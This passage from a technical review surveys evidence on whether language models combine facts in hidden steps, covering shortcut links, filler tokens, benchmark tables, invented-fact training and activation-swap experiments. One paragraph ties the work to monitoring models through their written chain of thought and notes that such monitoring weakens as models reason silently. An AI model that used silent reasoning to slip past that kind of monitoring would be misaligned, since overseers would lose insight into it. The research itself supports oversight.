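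The 80% figure is less decisive than it looks. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to search for shared passages in other collections of text. Lin and colleagues showed that a direct link can form between a subject and an answer that never appear together. The filters also do little to rule out parallel association, which is especially plausible for countries. Many things share a French or Japanese theme that could add support to an answer, whereas the events of 1984 have much less in common.

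### When an edited fact leaves the old answer in place

Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of the failures in their editing experiments to shortcuts. They also looked for these shortcuts inside the model, using feed-forward neurons that strongly affect whether it recalls a fact. Shortcuts were stronger when the starting subject and the final answer appeared together more often in training text. Models also relied on them more when the prompt gave a few solved examples than when it asked for written reasoning. Erasing the neurons responsible substantially reduced the failures attributed to shortcuts.

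The erasure is the most convincing part, because it shows that the direct links kept some of the old answers in place. But the 20% is a share of failed edits, so it doesn't show how often models use shortcuts in general.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues mention another reason an old answer can survive an edit. If a model has learned more than one copy of a fact, an editor may change the copy that answers the simple question and miss the one that the longer question uses. The model would then give the old answer even though it had taken both steps. A swap largely avoids this problem because it changes the intermediate concept in the activations, whichever copy of the fact produced it.

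### Two and three hops without written working

Models from late 2025 did much better on a newer set of questions, many of which have a number as the intermediate value. One question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts would connect Tesla with radon, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answer or learned a direct link between the two. Other questions depend on the order in which US states joined the union, or on who won a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in a given year.

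Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5% on each type of question. The set also avoids familiar phrases such as "the 17th US president". A model may treat that phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question as filler.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
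|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

Missing knowledge explains few of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse than Opus 4.

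The effect of the filler is surprising because the numbers are unrelated to the question and don't give the model more layers. The model processes the whole prompt in parallel, so any path from the question to the answer still goes through each layer only once. The filler does add token positions at which to compute, which may give the model extra chances to recall a fact.

If each hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time with filler, Gemini 3 Pro would answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to the 34% in the table. Without filler, the same rough calculation gives 21%, compared with the actual 18%. But for four hops with filler it gives about 22%, and actual accuracy was near chance. The model could be running out of layers, which would explain this sharp drop, although the four-hop questions may also be harder in other ways.

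Two variations of the test help show why multi-hop questions are hard. In one, the model had to add up the answers to several unrelated questions, which takes as many facts as a multi-hop question but lets the model recall them in any order. Models did better at this than at the same number of hops, but by less than the test's designer had expected, so recalling several facts at once is itself hard. In the other, the prompt included a lookup table for every hop. When the material appeared several times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all of the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Matching entries in a table is much simpler than recalling facts, but the result suggests that the model has more trouble retrieving each fact from its weights in time for the next step than handling the length of the chain.

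These results also bear on a January 2023 prediction by the researcher Leo Gao, who suggested that future language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. He proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each got this right in all 128 attempts. His harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (82). Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never got it right. Gemini's accuracy on a broader set of similar questions was only 36%, so Gao's question may have been relatively easy for it.

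The Gemini results are somewhat less certain because users can't turn off the model's hidden written reasoning. The test rejected any response that came with reasoning and limited responses to 20 tokens. The test's designer estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that undetected reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

A model probably has to represent 86 in some form to get from Tesla to radon, since little else connects the two. These questions are therefore better evidence for latent steps than questions about countries. But the evidence is indirect, because the test didn't involve changing 86 to 79 inside a model and checking whether the answer became gold.

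### Better pretraining and looped layers

Accuracy without written reasoning continued to improve in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a large step forward on multi-hop questions, including newly written ones that it can't have memorised. OpenAI researchers examined the causes of such improvements because they want to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which becomes harder when models need less of it. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity. A base model is a model after its initial training on large amounts of text and before any fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text:

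perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the correct next token).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning.

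This correlation doesn't show that better models take more latent steps. A model that predicts text better has probably stored more facts, and it may also have learned more direct links between subjects and answers. Either could raise its accuracy, so questions that exclude shortcuts remain necessary as models improve.

Wang, Low and colleagues report that some changes in architecture also help. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. If so, a fact stored in an early layer would be available again after the model found the bridge entity, much as in Biran and colleagues' back-patching experiments. Looping could make genuine two-step reasoning easier, but Astra's accuracy alone can't confirm that this is how it improved.

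### Facts that a model learns separately

Invented facts remove most of the uncertainty about training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on fictional facts and then asked them questions that combined two of those facts. No earlier text could have linked the subject of a question to its answer.

When the two facts came from separate documents, the models usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps, but failed if they had to answer immediately. They could combine the facts without writing out the steps when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real, such as when a model learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python and was then asked who created that language.

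Wang, Yue and colleagues offer one possible explanation in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained small transformers on invented facts and on some of the two-hop questions that combine them. The models first memorised the training questions and began to answer new ones only after much longer training, a delayed improvement known as grokking. By then they had formed a circuit in which lower layers found the bridge entity and upper layers used it to retrieve the second fact.

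This circuit worked for new combinations of facts that the model had already used in other two-hop questions, but not for facts it had learned only individually. A fact has to be available in the upper layers to serve as the second step, and nothing in training pushed the model to store it there if no training question used it that way. Looped transformers reduce this problem because they reuse the same stored facts, but they still don't generalise perfectly.

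The same reasoning could explain the results with Llama and GPT-4o. Training on a single new fact may store it only where the model uses it to answer simple questions. A natural fact about Python has appeared in many contexts during pretraining, so it is more likely to be available for a second step. In that case, failure to combine two invented facts is weak evidence about how models handle facts they learned in pretraining.

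Invented facts can't rule out every shortcut, because a model may build one while it learns them. When one of the facts is natural, for example, learning about Kevin might make the model's representation of him resemble Python's. The model might then find the creator by treating Kevin as another name for Python. Lin and colleagues described a shortcut of this kind in small networks. Swapping Python for another language would help to test for it, especially if the swap also worked for natural questions about the language.

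### Learning longer chains from examples

Researchers can control all the facts a model learns by training it from scratch. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They then tested the models on questions that required combining up to four facts, such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. The training data included every individual fact but none of the test questions.

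The larger version of the task had 500 people and 20 relations, and each relation linked a person to someone chosen at random. The table compares the number of training questions that gave high accuracy with the number of possible questions.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
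| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

With each extra hop, the training set grew tenfold but covered a smaller share of the possible questions. At four hops, the model could answer the millions of questions it hadn't seen, so memorising whole questions can't explain its accuracy.

Parallel association is also an unlikely explanation. Because the links are random, the word "teacher" doesn't make any particular answer more likely until the model has identified whose teacher the question refers to. Lin and colleagues' additive model became less accurate as they added relations, whereas this model was perfectly accurate with 20.

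Longer chains seem to take so many more training questions to learn because their relations can be combined in more ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the model needed no more training questions than it did for two hops. It still had to combine four facts, but there were far fewer possible combinations of relations.

The order of training also mattered. A model that learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop ones, could learn to answer four-hop questions from 100,000 examples instead of 2 million. Mixing easier questions into the training set from the start helped much less.

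#### Changing one person in the chain

To test whether the model used the people in between, the researchers patched activations at the last token before the answer. They chose pairs of questions whose chains differed by just one person. For example, one question might lead through Robert, Emma and Joel to Lisa, and the other through Adam, Emma and Joel to Lisa. The researchers copied the activation at one layer from the second question into the first and measured how much the probability of "Lisa" fell.

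This pairing is a useful control because both questions have the same answer. If the copied activation contained only the answer, "Lisa", copying it would not change the model's answer, but if it contained Adam, the model would apply the rest of the first question to the wrong person and probably give a different answer.

Changing the first person in the chain had its strongest effect in the first layer. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing people further along mattered in later layers. This is good evidence that the model used the people in order.

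It still falls short of a full swap test because Yao and colleagues reported only the loss of confidence in the old answer, which damage to the activation could also cause. They could have predicted which new answer the model should give by following the first question's remaining relations from Adam. The regular pattern across layers makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but seeing the model give the predicted answer would have been stronger evidence.

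#### How many layers a chain needs

The model needed more layers for longer chains. In the smaller version of the task, with 250 people and 10 relations, its accuracy was as follows.

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, a transformer needs at least

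*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

layers to follow *k* hops, where *p* is the number of bits in each number, *d* is the width of the residual stream and *H* is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on the starting person.

Since the relations come before the person's name in the question, information about them can reach the final tokens only through attention. Each head passes on a limited number of bits at each layer. The number of functions that *k* relations can form together may grow exponentially with *k*. In that case, the number of bits needed to identify the right function grows in proportion to *k*, and a model with too few layers can't pass on enough information.

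The theorem gets the general relationship right but is of almost no practical use here. For a model as wide as GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and 12 heads, 16-bit numbers make 8*pdH* about 1.2 million, so the formula allows a single layer to follow more than a million hops. The measured accuracies are much better evidence that the model needs more layers for more steps.

Those accuracies come from networks that learned almost nothing except this task. Ordinary text provides far less systematic practice at combining facts, and a general model also has to use its layers for many other purposes. The growing need for data persisted when the researchers started from a pretrained GPT-2 or trained larger models with up to 770 million parameters. This need may help explain why far larger models can often handle two hops but rarely four, though the results can't be extrapolated directly to those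 models.

### Swapping a number between hidden steps

Some models reason by producing a series of hidden vectors, feeding each one back in as the next input, before they write an answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a small model of this kind, trained with a method called CODI. During training, the model learns to write out each step of a calculation, and also to reach a similar internal state using six hidden vectors instead of the written steps.

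The task starts with the first input, *s*₁ = *x*₁, and repeats the calculation

*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁*x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 6, 7 and 4, the intermediate number is 6 × 7 + 1 = 43. The answer is the remainder of 43 × 4 + 1 = 173, which is 23.

A model can't solve this task in general by adding up separate cues. If the intermediate number is 1, changing the last input from 1 to 49 changes the answer from 2 to 0. If the intermediate number is 49, the same change takes the answer from 0 to 2. The effect of the last input therefore depends on the intermediate number, as it must in a genuine second step.

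Liang and Pan paired prompts with the same last input but different intermediate numbers. For example, the inputs 3, 7 and 4 give an intermediate number of 22 and an answer of 39. They copied the activation at one position from this prompt into the original prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed from 23 to 39.

| Position of the swap | Answer changed | Answer became the donor's |
|---|---|---|
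| Marker before the hidden vectors | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| First hidden vector | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Second hidden vector | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Swaps at the third vector still affected about half of the examples. Swaps at the fifth changed the answer to the donor's only 0.5% of the time, and swaps at the sixth never did.

The original and the donor have the same last input, so a successful swap should produce the donor's own answer. The swapped activation could therefore have carried either the intermediate number or the final answer. In another experiment, they changed the last input so that the model gave a wrong answer, then restored the hidden vectors' activations from the original run. This never corrected the answer, although it should have helped if those activations had contained the final answer. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the early vectors carried the intermediate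 number and that the model combined it with the last input later.

The later vectors still contain useful information, even though the late swaps failed. A probe could read the intermediate number from all six vectors, and the final position could use some of the later ones. Liang and Pan blocked the final position from attending to the hidden vectors and their surrounding markers, which cut accuracy to 3.8%. When they then unblocked one position at a time, the third vector alone restored accuracy to 94%, the fourth to 80% and the sixth to 28%.

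So the later vectors hold copies of the number that the model can use when it has no other source. A swap at the sixth vector probably fails because the earlier vectors still hold the original number. A swap at the start works better because the model computes the later vectors from the changed one.

#### Why longer chains looked different

With three hops, the model usually formed both intermediate numbers in order. With four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate numbers were reliably readable. Giving the model more hidden vectors didn't make it represent the full chain.

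Liang and Pan explain this partly by how much information each step preserves. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only five results (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so after such a step it no longer matters exactly which of the 50 possible numbers came before. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 lose information in this way, and the chance that none of the last three inputs is one of them is only about 7%. The model can therefore often do well by relying mainly on the last few steps.

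When the modulus is a prime number such as 41, every step is reversible and the answer still depends on all the earlier inputs. With such a modulus, the model was much less accurate, and the researchers could no longer read the last intermediate number from the hidden vectors. The same pattern appeared in a task without arithmetic, in which they directly controlled how many steps merged different states, so the result is less likely to be a peculiarity of prime numbers.

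The experiment gives unusually precise control over the intermediate number, but the model has only three layers and learned from written versions of the steps. When Liang and Pan removed the written steps from training, along with the pressure to match the model's internal states, the evidence of intermediate numbers on long chains disappeared. A model that learns only from questions and answers may therefore find a different solution, even if it has the capacity for the same hidden steps.
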